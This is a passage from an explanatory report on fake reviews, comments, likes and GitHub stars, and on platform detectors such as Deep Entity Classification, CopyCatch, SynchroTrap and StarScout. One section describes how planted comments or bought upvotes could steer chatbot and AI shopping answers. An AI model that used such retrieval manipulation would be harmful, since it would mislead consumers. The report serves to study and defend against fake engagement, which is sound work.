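Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on these products, compared with 23% on products that the researchers had not seen recruiting fake reviewers. The deletions usually came too late, because half of the deleted reviews had been up for 53 days or more, while half of the campaigns lasted six days or less. The products also kept most of their gains in the search results for at least two months after a campaign ended. Deleting fake reviews corrects the star average, but a product can keep benefiting from the sales and search position it gained while they were up.

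### The net neutrality comments

Governments also collect comments, usually before they change a rule. Officials are supposed to consider the arguments, but journalists and politicians often look at how many people are on each side.

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from slowing down websites or charging companies for faster delivery. New York state investigators found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

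Both sides of the net neutrality debate submitted fake comments. Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments in favour of repeal and half a million fake letters to Congress. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million fake comments supporting net neutrality. Investigators could not trace another 1.6 million fake comments supporting it, many of which gave addresses outside the United States.

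The industry's comments cost about 50 cents each, roughly ten times the price of a fake social media comment in 2022. The campaign was ostensibly paying for real supporters, and it hired lead generators, businesses that collect people's contact details for marketers. According to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*, these companies used gift cards and sweepstakes to draw people to their websites, where the companies were supposed to ask visitors to join the campaign. Almost all of the companies made up the responses instead.

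They did this by copying names and addresses they had already collected and claiming that those people had agreed to take part. One company used details stolen in a data breach and posted online. The student used software to submit comments under invented names. An agency could have caught many of the student's comments by checking whether each commenter existed. The industry's fakes carried real people's names, so the agency would have had to ask those people whether they had commented.

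A few suppliers accounted for most of the industry's fake comments. According to Insurance Journal (2023), Fluent was responsible for about 4.8 million, React2Media for about 329,000 and Opt-Intelligence for more than 250,000. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew of the fraud. However, they criticised the campaign's organisers for ignoring warning signs and hiding the industry's involvement.

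These findings do not show that fake comments caused the repeal. Fake comments supporting net neutrality outnumbered those against it by about 800,000, and the FCC repealed the rules anyway. Internal documents showed that the industry wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal. To do that, the campaign only had to make the public look divided, even if more comments opposed repeal than supported it.

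The case also shows how removing some fakes can make a count worse. Only about 4 million comments were genuine. If the FCC had removed all of the industry's fakes and none of the others, about 13.5 million comments would have remained, more than two-thirds of them fake comments for net neutrality. A detector that works better on one side's methods than on the other's can therefore distort the apparent balance of opinion even if everything it removes is fake.

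Law Street Media reports that three of the lead generators that worked on net neutrality had also worked on more than 100 other campaigns, which produced about a million fake comments on other proposed rules and more than 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions.

### Later consultations

To overturn the majority on a yes-or-no question, a campaign needs more fake responses than the gap between the two sides. Fakes overturned the majority in the raw responses to a 2023 British consultation on youth vaping and smoking. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) reports Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore's finding that the health department had classed 90,835 of the 118,756 responses as fraudulent. Almost all of these opposed restrictions on disposable vapes.

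Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that 81.3% of respondents appeared to oppose the restrictions when every response was counted, but 79.6% supported them once the flagged responses were removed. Given about 27,900 genuine responses, roughly 16,500 fakes would have been enough to produce a tie, and the consultation received more than five times that many.

All but two of the flagged responses had answers to only three questions, and none contained any written text. The department said fraudulent responses did not follow the order in which a person would fill in the survey, and that many were duplicates sent rapidly from a small number of internet addresses. It removed the fraudulent responses before using the results, and the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* reports only "nearly 28,000 responses".

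The department refused Maani and Gilmore's requests for the full data, citing cost and legal exemptions. It gave them only the content of the flagged responses, so they could not check its work. They also could not tell who sent the responses. The Guardian described the senders as AI bots, but the researchers did not identify the technology, and ticking boxes does not require a language model.

A large organised response can come from real people, because many organisations ask their supporters to send a standard letter. In an earlier British consultation on plain cigarette packaging, 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from campaigns.

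Until recently, a single comment could inflate the comment count on Regulations.gov, where US federal agencies collect comments. Anyone who attached a file could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the total. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this on a Bureau of Land Management proposal, whose count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day.

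Journalists who relied on these totals cited 500,000 comments on proposed changes to federal grant rules, when the real number was about 164,000. An organisation might honestly report the number of people who signed its petition, so the difference does not prove that anyone lied. But readers could not tell a petition count from an invented number. The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on 4 September 2026 and relabelled the count a week later.

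### AI-assisted letters to regulators

A case in Southern California is more typical of what regulators now face. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, the region's air pollution agency, voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. The agency had received more than 20,000 messages opposing the rules. It usually receives only a handful of comments on an agenda item, according to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a republished Los Angeles Times investigation.

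The messages came through CiviClick, a company that calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". It advertises AI tools that help write individual letters, which are harder to spot than thousands of copies of the same letter. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign but did not answer questions about who paid for it. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its database.

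The agency's cybersecurity team wrote to a small sample of the supposed senders, and five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it. Even if those five people were typical, the share of unauthorised messages could be from about 15% to 95%. The low end would still mean about 3,000 messages in the names of people who never agreed to them. The agency concluded that it had too few replies to judge.

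It's also unclear how much of the text AI wrote, or whether the messages decided the vote. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the messages almost certainly had an influence, and Planning Magazine wrote that they had swayed the decision. The vote was 7–5, so one member changing sides would have produced a tie. But the board was also under other pressure. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue, almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and many of the roughly 250 people who attended the meeting objected to the cost.

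California Environmental Voters, which supported the rules, cites a similar case in North Carolina, where local officials said residents had denied sending CiviClick messages about gas projects. CleanTechnica (2026) reports that a business-organised group in the San Francisco Bay Area used Speak4, another platform with AI features, to email the board of the regional air agency. It also reports that California lawmakers asked the state's attorney general to investigate the Southern California campaign.

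A message is fake if its named sender did not agree to it. As with the kettle review, using AI does not in itself make it fake. Regulators can find out whether the senders agreed only by asking enough of them.

### Brand sentiment

Companies use sentiment scores to judge what the public thinks of their brands. A simple version is the share of comments that are favourable.

Suppose a brand receives 400 comments in a week, half of them favourable. Adding a hundred fake compliments would raise the favourable share to 60% and cost about €5 at 2022 prices. If a competitor bought a hundred fake complaints instead, the share would fall to 40%.

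A sentiment score includes any fake comments the platform has failed to remove. More accurate sentiment software would not fix this, because it would correctly label a fake compliment as a compliment. Working out whether a customer wrote the comment usually requires looking at the account's behaviour rather than the wording.

Counting accounts instead of comments limits the damage from accounts that post repeatedly. In the Romanian TikTok data, it would cut the count for the most common slogan by nearly half. This method does not help against a seller who uses each account only once. Giving more weight to comments with many likes can make the distortion worse, since likes are also for sale.

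### AI answers

Chatbots and AI search tools increasingly summarise reviews or tell people what to buy. Many search the web, select a few pages or passages, and write an answer from those. A fake comment can affect the answer if the system selects it, even when genuine comments greatly outnumber the fakes.

If 5% of 1,000 comments are fake and a tool reads ten comments chosen at random, there is a 40% chance that it will read at least one fake. Real systems don't choose at random. If a tool gives priority to the comments with the most upvotes, a single fake with enough purchased votes could be among the ones it reads every time.

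Summaries of complaints may be especially easy to distort. If a product has 1,000 reviews averaging 4.3 stars, 12 one-star fakes would lower the average to 4.26, and the page would still show 4.3. But if all 12 said the battery had caught fire, a summary of common problems might well include that claim and put customers off.

Fake engagement can also affect AI answers indirectly. A chatbot that relies on news reports could repeat the figure of 500,000 comments on the grant rules. A shopping assistant that starts with a store's top search results would favour products whose sellers had bought fake reviews to rank higher, as the Amazon sellers did. It might continue to favour them long after the store had deleted the reviews.

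How often any of this happens is much less certain. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, lists earlier studies of how language models choose products. Some examined whether models favour popular products, others whether cognitive biases make their recommendations vulnerable, and several looked at generative engine optimisation, the practice of shaping online content so that AI systems are more likely to use it. According to the audit, in most of the research on shopping recommendations, researchers wrote their own questions and sent them to the models through programming interfaces instead of testing the apps consumers use. The effects in those apps could be larger or smaller.

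Evidence that a seller can influence a model by rewriting its own product page would not show that fake comments work too. The seller controls every word of that page, whereas a planted comment has to get past the site's moderators and then compete with all the other comments to influence the model's answer. There doesn't yet seem to be a firm figure for how many planted comments it takes to change a chatbot's recommendation, or anything comparable to Luca's estimate of what a Yelp star is worth.

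Marketers who sell this service can easily mistake chance for success, because a chatbot may give different answers to the same question. If it recommends a brand 30% of the time, a marketer who asks ten times before a campaign and ten times afterwards might see the brand go from three mentions to five. Five or more mentions would come up about 15% of the time even if the campaign had done nothing. Reliably detecting a real rise from 30% to 40% would take around 350 questions before the campaign and as many after it. Even then, the rise could be due to an update to the model or to the brand's other advertising.

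Random assignment would solve most of these problems, as it did in the experiments on upvotes. Researchers could save copies of a set of web pages, add fake comments to a random selection of them, and ask the same questions of a chatbot that reads only the saved copies. This would measure the comments' effect without deceiving any shoppers. It would not show whether a live site would have removed the comments first, or whether the chatbot's own search would have found them.

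## Checking a single account

Most fake engagement comes through accounts, so platforms try to remove bad accounts before their likes and comments affect a score. An outsider can read an account's profile and posts and usually count its followers. The platform also knows how the account was created and what it does when it isn't posting.

### What only the platform can see

| Signal | What the platform can see | What a seller needs to fake it |
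|---|---|---|
| Device | How many accounts use the same phone or computer | More phones |
| Network | Which other accounts signed up from the same internet address | More connections |
| Registration | When each account signed up, and with what browser | Slower and more varied sign-ups |
| Sessions | The order and timing of everything the account does | Activity that resembles a person's whole visit, not just the posts |
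| Friend requests | How many requests other people refuse | Real people who accept |

All of these cost more to fake than text. A language model can write a thousand different comments for almost nothing, but a thousand accounts that each seem to have their own phone require a lot of hardware. A seller can save money by running more accounts on each phone, but the overlap then becomes easier to notice.

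Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a network of more than 500,000 Facebook accounts and Pages that used AI-generated images to find targets for gift-card fraud. The accounts appeared to come from many countries, but a small number of devices connected to a disproportionately large number of them, which nobody could have learned from reading the posts. Meta traced the core of the network to people in Nigeria.

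Registration details have been used to detect suspicious accounts for over a decade. MIT Technology Review's *Buying 120000 Twitter Accounts Reveals New Way to Block Spam* (2013) reports that the researcher Grier and his colleagues bought accounts in bulk, then used Twitter's data on them to train software to recognise suspicious sign-ups. The software used the timing of registrations, the names on the accounts, details of the browser and computer, and other clues that Twitter kept secret. The sellers could solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted-word puzzles meant to stop software from signing up. Grier said these puzzles didn't seem to have affected the sellers' costs at all.

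Platforms can also study the order of an account's actions. *TIES* (2020) describes a Facebook system that learned from sequences of interactions among accounts, posts, Pages and groups, because fake accounts interact differently from normal ones. A patent by Verbus and Wang, *Deep learning to detect abusive sequences of user activity in online network*, covers a similar method that uses the raw sequence of a user's activity directly.

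Outsiders may not see everything an account posts. *Manipulating Twitter Through Deletions* (2022) points out that Twitter's public data excluded deleted tweets, so an account could post in bulk and delete the tweets before researchers collected them.

Many fake accounts don't last long enough to post anything. Facebook took down 1.3 billion abusive accounts in the last quarter of 2020, most of them within minutes of registration, according to the slides for *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen et al., 2021). Meta told the UK Parliament that it had acted on about 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025 and found 99.9% of them before any user reported them. That percentage covers only the accounts Meta caught, so it doesn't measure recall and would be just as high if Meta had missed millions of others.

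### Deep Entity Classification

Some abusive accounts look ordinary enough to pass the early checks. Xu and colleagues designed Deep Entity Classification (DEC) to catch them, and by 2021 it had been running at Facebook for more than two years. Meta may have changed or replaced it since then, but the researchers' paper explains in unusual detail how a large platform evaluated accounts.

DEC judges an account mainly by its neighbours. Someone who runs a fake account can choose its stated age and country and how many friend requests it sends, but has much less control over the average age of its friends or the number of requests those friends send. Xu and colleagues call the account's own properties "direct features" and statistics about its neighbours "deep features", and DEC uses only the deep features.

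They left out direct features partly because of an earlier experiment, in which a spam detector gave so much weight to whether an account had posted a link that it flagged almost everyone who posted links.

DEC collects its features when an account does something on Facebook, and it checks new accounts more often than long-active ones. It looks at the people, groups, photos, devices and internet addresses connected to the account, and usually at what those connect to. It samples up to 50 neighbours for each feature and calculates statistics such as their average age or how many different countries they come from. This produces more than 20,000 features per account. If a script registers hundreds of accounts from one internet address, for example, the features of that address and of the other accounts will reveal it.

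A model with so many features needs a huge number of examples, far more than human reviewers can label. The researchers therefore trained it in two stages:

1. **Rough labels.** The researchers gathered more than 30 million accounts that user reports, automatic rules or investigations of earlier attacks had marked as abusive. They added about 260 million randomly chosen accounts without such marks. When reviewers checked a sample of the rough labels, 90–95% were correct. A neural network learned to recognise four categories at once (fake, hijacked, spam and scam accounts) and, in doing so, condensed the 20,000 features into 32 numbers.
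2. **Careful labels.** Human reviewers labelled 240,000 accounts, half of them abusive. The researchers used these to train a small set of decision trees, which take the 32 numbers and give the account its final score.

With the second stage, DEC found 50% of the abusive accounts in a test, compared with 22% for a version trained only on rough labels. The test used accounts that had already passed Facebook's early checks, with the threshold set so that 95% of flagged accounts were abusive. A model based on each account's own behaviour could not reach that precision at any threshold.

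Half of the accounts in that test were abusive, which makes high precision easier to reach than on Facebook, so the results from live use are more informative. Reviewers checked random samples of the accounts that DEC flagged over a month, and precision never fell below 97%.

During that month, an average of 3.8% of Facebook accounts were abusive. Xu and colleagues estimated that the figure would have been 5.2% if the accounts that only DEC caught had remained, and so reported a 27% reduction. They did not compare Facebook with a version that lacked DEC, and other systems might have caught some of those accounts later. The 27% also covers all abusive accounts, including hijacked ones, so the reduction in fake accounts alone could be larger or smaller.

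Facebook had previously seen attackers adapt to new detection systems within hours, but the researchers reported no such cases after DEC's launch. This supports their argument that deep features are hard to fake, although all the evidence comes from Facebook.

A seller could try to control an account's neighbours by connecting fake accounts to one another. But a group with no outside links is suspicious, and if it has them, DEC includes data from real people whom the seller doesn't control.

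Judging people by their connections can also hurt honest users, because someone who accepts many friend requests from fake accounts may start to look fake too. Xu and colleagues thought a single bad connection would not be enough to get a real account classified as fake. Users DEC flagged could ask for a human review.

### Dormant accounts

DEC had little data on accounts that had few connections or did almost nothing. Xu and colleagues acknowledged this but argued that such accounts have less impact on other users, which is true only while the accounts stay inactive.

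In 2026 Meta disabled more than 575,000 Facebook accounts, most of them dormant, in a network created mainly in Pakistan. It concluded that someone had used scripts to create the accounts in bursts, then stored them so they would look older and more legitimate. Another group would probably have used them later, though Meta could not rule out that the same operator created them and planned to use them.

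Detectors that rely on behaviour had almost nothing to examine, but the names revealed many of the accounts as fake. Software seemed to have generated them in Hindi without following the rules of the language. One name was two consonants, each repeated three times, which Meta compared to naming someone "SSSSS KKKKK". Meta also found unusual signals at registration but did not say what they were. Those signals may be more useful in the long run, because a seller can correct names more easily than sign-up patterns.

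Meta (2026) acknowledged in March that scammers may wait before using an account maliciously. Its recent publications describe individual cases and total removals but explain detection in much less detail than the DEC paper does, so outsiders can't tell how much better Meta has become at finding such accounts.

### Behaviour that changes too little or too much

A dormant account has to become active to be useful, and its behaviour may then change abruptly. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such changes can expose fake accounts. The method needs only public posts, so people outside the platform can use it too.

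The researchers first converted each account's activity into a string of symbols using Behavioral Languages for Online Characterization (BLOC). A "T" stands for an original post, an "r" for a repost, a "p" for a reply and a dot for a long pause. If an account replies to someone, writes a post after a long pause and reposts something after another long pause, its string is "p.T.r". A second set of symbols shows whether each post contains text, links, hashtags, images or mentions of other users.

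They then divided the string into segments. A new segment could start after every four actions, after a pause of more than an hour, or at the start of each week. They compared each segment either with the one before it or with the account's entire earlier history.

One way to compare segments is to count the symbols in each. Suppose an account makes three posts and one repost in one session, then one post and three reposts in the next. If the method counts only single symbols, the cosine distance between the two sessions is 0.4, where 0 means the same mix and 1 means no symbols in common.

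The other method also takes order into account. It uses a file compressor, which saves space by finding repeated patterns. If C₁ and C₂ are the compressed sizes of the two segments, and C₁₂ is the compressed size of both joined together, the distance is:

(C₁₂ − the smaller of C₁ and C₂) ÷ the larger of C₁ and C₂

For example, if each segment compresses to 40 bytes and the two together compress to 44, the second adds little new information, and the distance is 0.1. If they compress to 76 bytes together, the distance is 0.9.

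Human accounts mostly had distances between 0.1 and 0.3. People have habits but don't follow them exactly. Some groups of bots changed much less, as expected from software that repeats a routine. Others changed much more, perhaps because their operators had given them a new purpose or wanted to avoid detection.

Neither pattern proves that an account is fake. The Fox News account, the researchers' example of repetitive behaviour, is partly automated but honest about who runs it. A real person's behaviour might also change sharply after a new job or during an election.

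The researchers summarised each account's distances in 20 numbers and trained a classifier on accounts with known labels. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, with 1 as a perfect result:

| Test | Behaviour change | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| 32,056 bots and 42,773 humans | 0.86 | 0.92 (Botometer) |
| fox8 cryptocurrency network and an equal number of humans | 0.94 | 0.99 (shared reposts or posting times) |
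| 32 influence campaigns, on average | 0.88 | 0.76 (posting times) |

The method beat its competitors only on the influence campaigns, which used a wider range of tactics than fox8. Its scores on those campaigns ranged from 0.71 for one linked to Qatar to 1.00 for two others, one from China and one from Venezuela. Accounts in the same campaign tended to change in similar ways, even when those changes differed from the ones in other campaigns.

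That similarity may have made the test easier than real detection. The researchers tested one account at a time and trained the classifier on all the others, so the training data included other accounts from the same campaign. The results show that the method can find more of a campaign's accounts once investigators know some of them, but they are weaker evidence that it can find a new campaign.

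The bot test also included only accounts with at least 20 tweets. BLOC as used here did not record likes or follows, so it would not detect an account that only sells likes.

### Botometer and its critics

Botometer was long the best-known way for outsiders to check a Twitter account. Researchers at Indiana University built it to score how closely an account resembled known bots, based on its profile, posts, social connections and timing. A high score did not show who ran the account or whether they were deceiving anyone.

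Many researchers nevertheless chose a cut-off and counted every account above it as a bot. Pew Research Center's *Bots in the Twittersphere* (2018) found that a cut-off of about 0.43 was the most accurate for a sample of 206 accounts labelled by a third party. A different sample might have produced a different cut-off. Botometer's developers also changed its features and training data over the years, so scores from different versions usually weren't comparable.

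In 2020 Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser published a test of Botometer on 4,134 accounts that they knew to be either bots or humans. Over three months, the scores varied enough to misclassify accounts even with a cautious cut-off. The tool was especially imprecise for accounts in German.

In 2022, Florian Gallwitz and Michael Kreil inspected hundreds of accounts that peer-reviewed studies had counted as social bots based on Botometer scores. They found no malicious bots, and most of the accounts clearly belonged to ordinary people.

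Part of the problem is that bots are a small share of accounts. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 accounts are bots, and a tool catches 90% of the bots but wrongly flags 5% of the humans. It will flag 450 bots and 475 humans, so more than half of the "bots" in a study that relies on the tool will be human.

Botometer's developers had advised against using a fixed cut-off, partly because few accounts are completely automated. Two of them, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, later accepted in a paper they co-wrote that biases and exaggerated results were common in research on social bots, but they called for more rigorous work rather than an end to it. *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter's bot problem?* (2022) attributes some of the disagreement to definitions, since companies, researchers and journalists don't all mean the same thing by "bot". Different definitions could explain disagreement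 about a harmless automated account, but not why a study counted a person with no sign of automation as a bot.

In *Bot or not*, Twitter also criticized commercial bot-checking services, saying that they often relied on its free public data and produced research that did not hold up to scrutiny. Twitter had an interest in playing down the number of bots, and outsiders could not check its private data. Ordinary users' guesses were no better. Yoel Roth, who worked at Twitter, spent weeks reviewing accounts that other users had dismissed with replies like "Whatever, bot", and none turned out to be automated or fake.

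Botometer also failed to flag real bots, including almost all of the fox8 accounts. It is still unclear how well outsiders can detect bots, even with newer detectors. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 215 papers, cites one controlled test with detection accuracy above 98% and another in which up to 29.6% of bots enhanced with language models escaped detection.

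In 2023 Twitter, which became X that year, ended most free access to its data and began charging $100 a month for even basic access. Botometer stopped scoring current activity and switched to an archive of scores based on data from before June 2023. An archived score can't show whether someone has since sold or repurposed the account. New research is also limited. All the Twitter data in a 2026 paper by Ariyarathne and colleagues dates from before the name change.

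### Accounts that pass the checks

A hijacked account has a real history and real friends, so checks designed to find newly made fakes may miss it. A new device or a sudden change in behaviour may still reveal the hijacking. In *SocialWatch*, Huang, Xie and colleagues used measures of users' connections and activity to find both hijacked accounts and accounts that attackers had created. A hijacker who adds only an occasional like while the owner keeps using the account leaves much less evidence.

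Rented accounts are even harder to detect because the owner cooperates, and so are the accounts of real users who let software like or follow on their behalf for part of the day. Both kinds of account have real friends, and most of their activity is genuine. Xu and colleagues did not design DEC to catch people who broke the rules with their own accounts. They considered this group relatively small and left it to other systems.

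Checking a single account can also fail to catch the reviewers whom Amazon sellers recruited on Facebook. Suppose one of them reviews 20 products she chose herself and two for which a seller refunded her. Her phone, purchase history and writing are her own. A check of her account would correctly find that she is a real customer, but it would not reveal that two of her reviews are fake.

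## Finding accounts that act on the same things at the same time

A recruited reviewer's account can pass every check when it is examined alone. But the seller who recruited her also recruited other people, who review the same product at around the same time. If some of them review many of the same products together, coincidence is unlikely. This overlap is often the best evidence available for likes, star ratings and follows, because they contain no text to examine.

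To look for accounts that act on the same things at the same time, a platform can treat its records as a graph with accounts on one side and their targets, such as pages, videos or products, on the other. Each like or follow links an account to a target and is marked with the time it happened.

Sellers create the overlap because it saves them money. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) points out that customers want a certain number of likes by a deadline, and that accounts and computers cost money to run. A seller with 1,000 accounts who promises 1,000 likes by Friday has to use every account on the same page that week, then reuse them all for the next customer.

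### CopyCatch

*CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) described a system that Facebook was using to find fake Likes on Pages. The system looks for at least n accounts that all Liked the same m Pages, with the Likes on each Page falling within a fixed window of time. The window is the same length for every Page but can fall on different dates.

| | Page A | Page B | Page C | Page D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
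| Account 1 | Mon 09:02 | Wed 14:10 | Fri 20:31 | |
| Account 2 | Mon 09:15 | Wed 14:22 | Fri 20:05 | Tue 11:00 |
| Account 3 | Mon 09:40 | Wed 14:51 | Fri 20:48 | |
| Account 4 | Mon 09:20 | Sat 08:00 | | Sun 17:30 |

If lockstep means that at least three accounts Liked the same three or more Pages, each within a one-hour window, then accounts 1 to 3 are in lockstep. Account 4 Liked only Page A at the same time as the others, which any fan might do.

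A seller could avoid this strict rule by having each account skip a Page now and then, so CopyCatch also includes accounts that match the group on only a set share of its Pages. It ignores an account's other Likes, so adding hundreds of ordinary ones doesn't hide the group.

Checking every combination of accounts and Pages would take far too long on a site with billions of Likes. CopyCatch instead grows each group from a seed:

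1. Pick one Like at random and note its Page and time.
2. Find other accounts that Liked the Page at about that time, and take a sample if there are too many.
3. Add the other Pages that most of these accounts Liked at about the same time as one another, until the group has m Pages.
4. Move each Page's window to the average time of the group's Likes, and look again for accounts that match on enough Pages.
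5. Repeat the last two steps for a few rounds.

The system runs many searches in parallel. In one test, Beutel and his colleagues ran it 20 times with 1,000 seeds each. After the eleventh run, only 13% of the accounts caught in an average run were new, which suggested to them that they had found most of the attacks. The test is weaker evidence about small attacks, because a random seed is more likely to land in a large one. When the researchers planted attacks in artificial data, a single run caught nearly all the accounts in the large attacks but had trouble with attacks that barely met the limits.

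Facebook also investigated 22 randomly chosen groups that CopyCatch caught in February 2013 and found that all had produced Likes deceptively. Only five groups consisted of fake accounts. Malicious browser extensions were behind 13 others, and the remaining four involved other malware, stolen passwords or trickery. In most of these groups, someone checking a single account could have found a real person with a real history.

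### SynchroTrap

CopyCatch relies on the fact that an account can Like a Page only once. But accounts can log in or upload photos many times, so Cao and colleagues designed a more general system, SynchroTrap, which compares accounts in pairs.

SynchroTrap records the account, the time and an object for each action. For a like or a follow, the object is the target. For a login or a photo upload, it is the internet address that the account used. Two actions match if they share an object and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour.

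The system then calculates the Jaccard similarity of the two accounts, which is the number of matches divided by the number of different actions the accounts took between them:

matches ÷ (actions by the first account + actions by the second − matches)

Suppose two accounts each like 20 videos in a day, including 15 of the same videos within an hour of each other. Their similarity is 15 ÷ (20 + 20 − 15) = 0.6. Accounts with no matching likes score 0, and accounts whose likes all match score 1.

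SynchroTrap links every pair of accounts whose similarity is above a chosen threshold, and each group of connected accounts forms a cluster. Two accounts with no targets in common can therefore be in the same cluster if a chain of similar accounts joins them. This helps when a seller rotates accounts among customers, but one mistaken link can also pull a real user into a cluster. Facebook discarded clusters of fewer than 200 accounts because it had found that almost all accounts in larger clusters were malicious.

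Facebook had more than 600 million daily users at the time, which makes about 180 quadrillion possible pairs to compare. SynchroTrap avoids most of these comparisons by comparing only accounts that acted on the same object. It also processes each day separately and adds up the results, typically over a week.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns and more than two million accounts on Facebook and Instagram:

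| Action | Campaigns | Accounts | Accounts that other systems missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page likes | 201 | 730,000 | 555,000 | 99.0% |
| Instagram follows | 531 | 589,000 | 523,000 | 99.7% |
| Logins | 321 | 564,000 | 552,000 | 100% |
| App installs | 74 | 164,000 | No earlier system to compare | 100% |
| Photo uploads | 29 | 120,000 | No earlier system to compare | 100% |

Facebook's security staff estimated precision by inspecting random samples of the accounts SynchroTrap caught. Nobody could estimate recall, since there was no list of all the malicious accounts on the site. But SynchroTrap caught many accounts that other systems had missed. Some were well connected to legitimate users, so a system that judged accounts by their friends would probably have passed them.

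### Coincidences and popular targets

The two accounts in the example liked 15 of the same videos. If each had chosen its 20 videos independently from 10,000 equally popular ones, the expected overlap would be 20 × 20 ÷ 10,000 = 0.04 videos. Counting only likes within an hour of each other would reduce this to about 0.003, assuming that both accounts spread their likes evenly over the day.

Smaller overlaps are weaker evidence because a platform compares so many accounts. Any given pair is very unlikely to share two or more videos by chance, but among a million accounts choosing in this way, about 350 million pairs would. Only about 140 pairs would share five or more.

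But videos aren't equally popular. Suppose each account picks ten of its 20 videos from the day's 20 most popular, and the other ten from everything else. The expected overlap rises to about five videos, 125 times as many. Timing may not separate real users from fake accounts either, because people tend to watch new videos soon after they come out. If a channel posts 15 short clips in one evening, two fans with notifications on could easily like all 15 within an hour of each other. If each of them also likes five other videos that day, their similarity is 0.6, the same as in the example.

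A sudden burst of attention causes similar problems on GitHub. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026), a study of software for building teams of AI agents, looked for three warning signs: a new account, an empty profile, and an hour in which a project gained at least 50 stars. It flagged any star with two or more. One burst came while a demo of AutoGPT, an early AI agent, was popular. Anyone who joined GitHub because of the demo and starred the project that evening could have had two warning signs, or all three if their profile was empty. According to the study itself, such bursts can come from either star sellers or real viral interest.

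One solution is to give popular targets less weight, as TF-IDF does. Another is to require matches on several unrelated targets. A channel's fans act together on its videos, but they have no reason to all move on to the same dentist and then the same new cryptocurrency. An engagement seller's accounts move between unrelated targets together because they follow customers' orders.

### Six million suspected fake stars

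Researchers outside a platform can rarely look for lockstep behaviour across a whole site, because they can't see who liked what and when. GitHub is an exception because it publishes a record of almost everything users do in public, including every star they give to a repository (the page that holds a project's code).

He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, used this record to build a detector called StarScout. They ran it on 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024, looking for two patterns:

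- **Low activity.** The account has starred only one repository and done at most one other thing, in the same repository on the same day. StarScout counts these stars only if a repository has at least 50 suspected fakes, because many sellers have a minimum order of 50.
- **Lockstep.** StarScout uses the CopyCatch method to find groups of at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories, in which each repository received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days.

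The two patterns complement each other. A seller who discards each account after one star leaves many nearly empty accounts but no lockstep group, while a seller who reuses accounts avoids the low-activity pattern but risks creating a lockstep one. Lockstep accounted for 4.93 million of the suspected stars and low activity for 1.06 million.

A repository with fake stars hasn't necessarily bought them. The researchers found that many very popular projects had a small proportion of suspected fakes, probably because fake accounts star well-known projects to look normal. They therefore counted a repository as having run a campaign only if it had at least one month with more than 50 suspected fakes that made up over half of that month's stars. Suspected fakes also had to make up more than 10% of all its stars.

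| | Before the filter | After the filter | Random comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected fake stars | 6.0 million | 3.81 million | |
| Repositories | 26,254 | 18,617 | |
| Repositories already deleted | 70% | 90% | 5% |
| Accounts already deleted | 19% | 57% | 3.5% |

The researchers used the deletion rates as a rough test of precision, reasoning that GitHub often removes fake accounts and malicious projects. The rates support the filtered figures much better than the unfiltered total of six million, since more than 80% of the accounts behind those stars still existed. But GitHub might have missed those accounts. A deleted repository is also imperfect evidence of fake stars, because GitHub removes projects for other reasons, such as malware or copyright violations.

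To estimate recall, the researchers checked StarScout's results against a malware network that other investigators had already exposed. StarScout had found 688 of the network's 847 repositories (81%) and 11,903 of its 15,672 accounts (76%). It might do worse with a software company that bought stars more discreetly. It would also miss most small orders, and one seller on the researchers' list offered as few as 20 stars.

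The researchers did not buy stars to test StarScout, because that would have funded the sellers and created spam for other developers. They also warned against punishing anyone on StarScout's evidence alone. Even if 99% of the repositories it identified had bought stars, more than 180 would be false positives. GitHub can check StarScout's findings against private data such as IP addresses.

Fake stars were rare until 2022 and surged in 2024. In July 2024, 3,499 repositories had fake star campaigns, about 17% of all repositories that received at least 50 stars that month. Most of the campaigns seem to have promoted malware. Deleted repositories often had names suggesting that they offered pirated software, cryptocurrency bots or game cheats, and 84% of all repositories with campaigns were active for less than ten days. In a sample of 299 surviving repositories, 31% were spam or phishing and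 15% were AI projects.

Criminals have kept using the method. *Fake GitHub Stars and AI Videos Mask a Crypto Clipper* (Mascellino, 2026) describes cryptocurrency-stealing malware disguised with fake stars and AI-narrated YouTube videos. In December 2026, *Новый вредоносный репозиторий каждые 30 секунд* (Antipov, 2026) reported a scheme involving hundreds of thousands of stars that was flooding GitHub and the AI platform Hugging Face with malicious repositories aimed at gamers.

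### What the stars did for the projects that bought them

He and colleagues examined whether fake stars attracted real ones. They followed repositories month by month and compared the real stars each one gained with the real and fake stars it had gained earlier:

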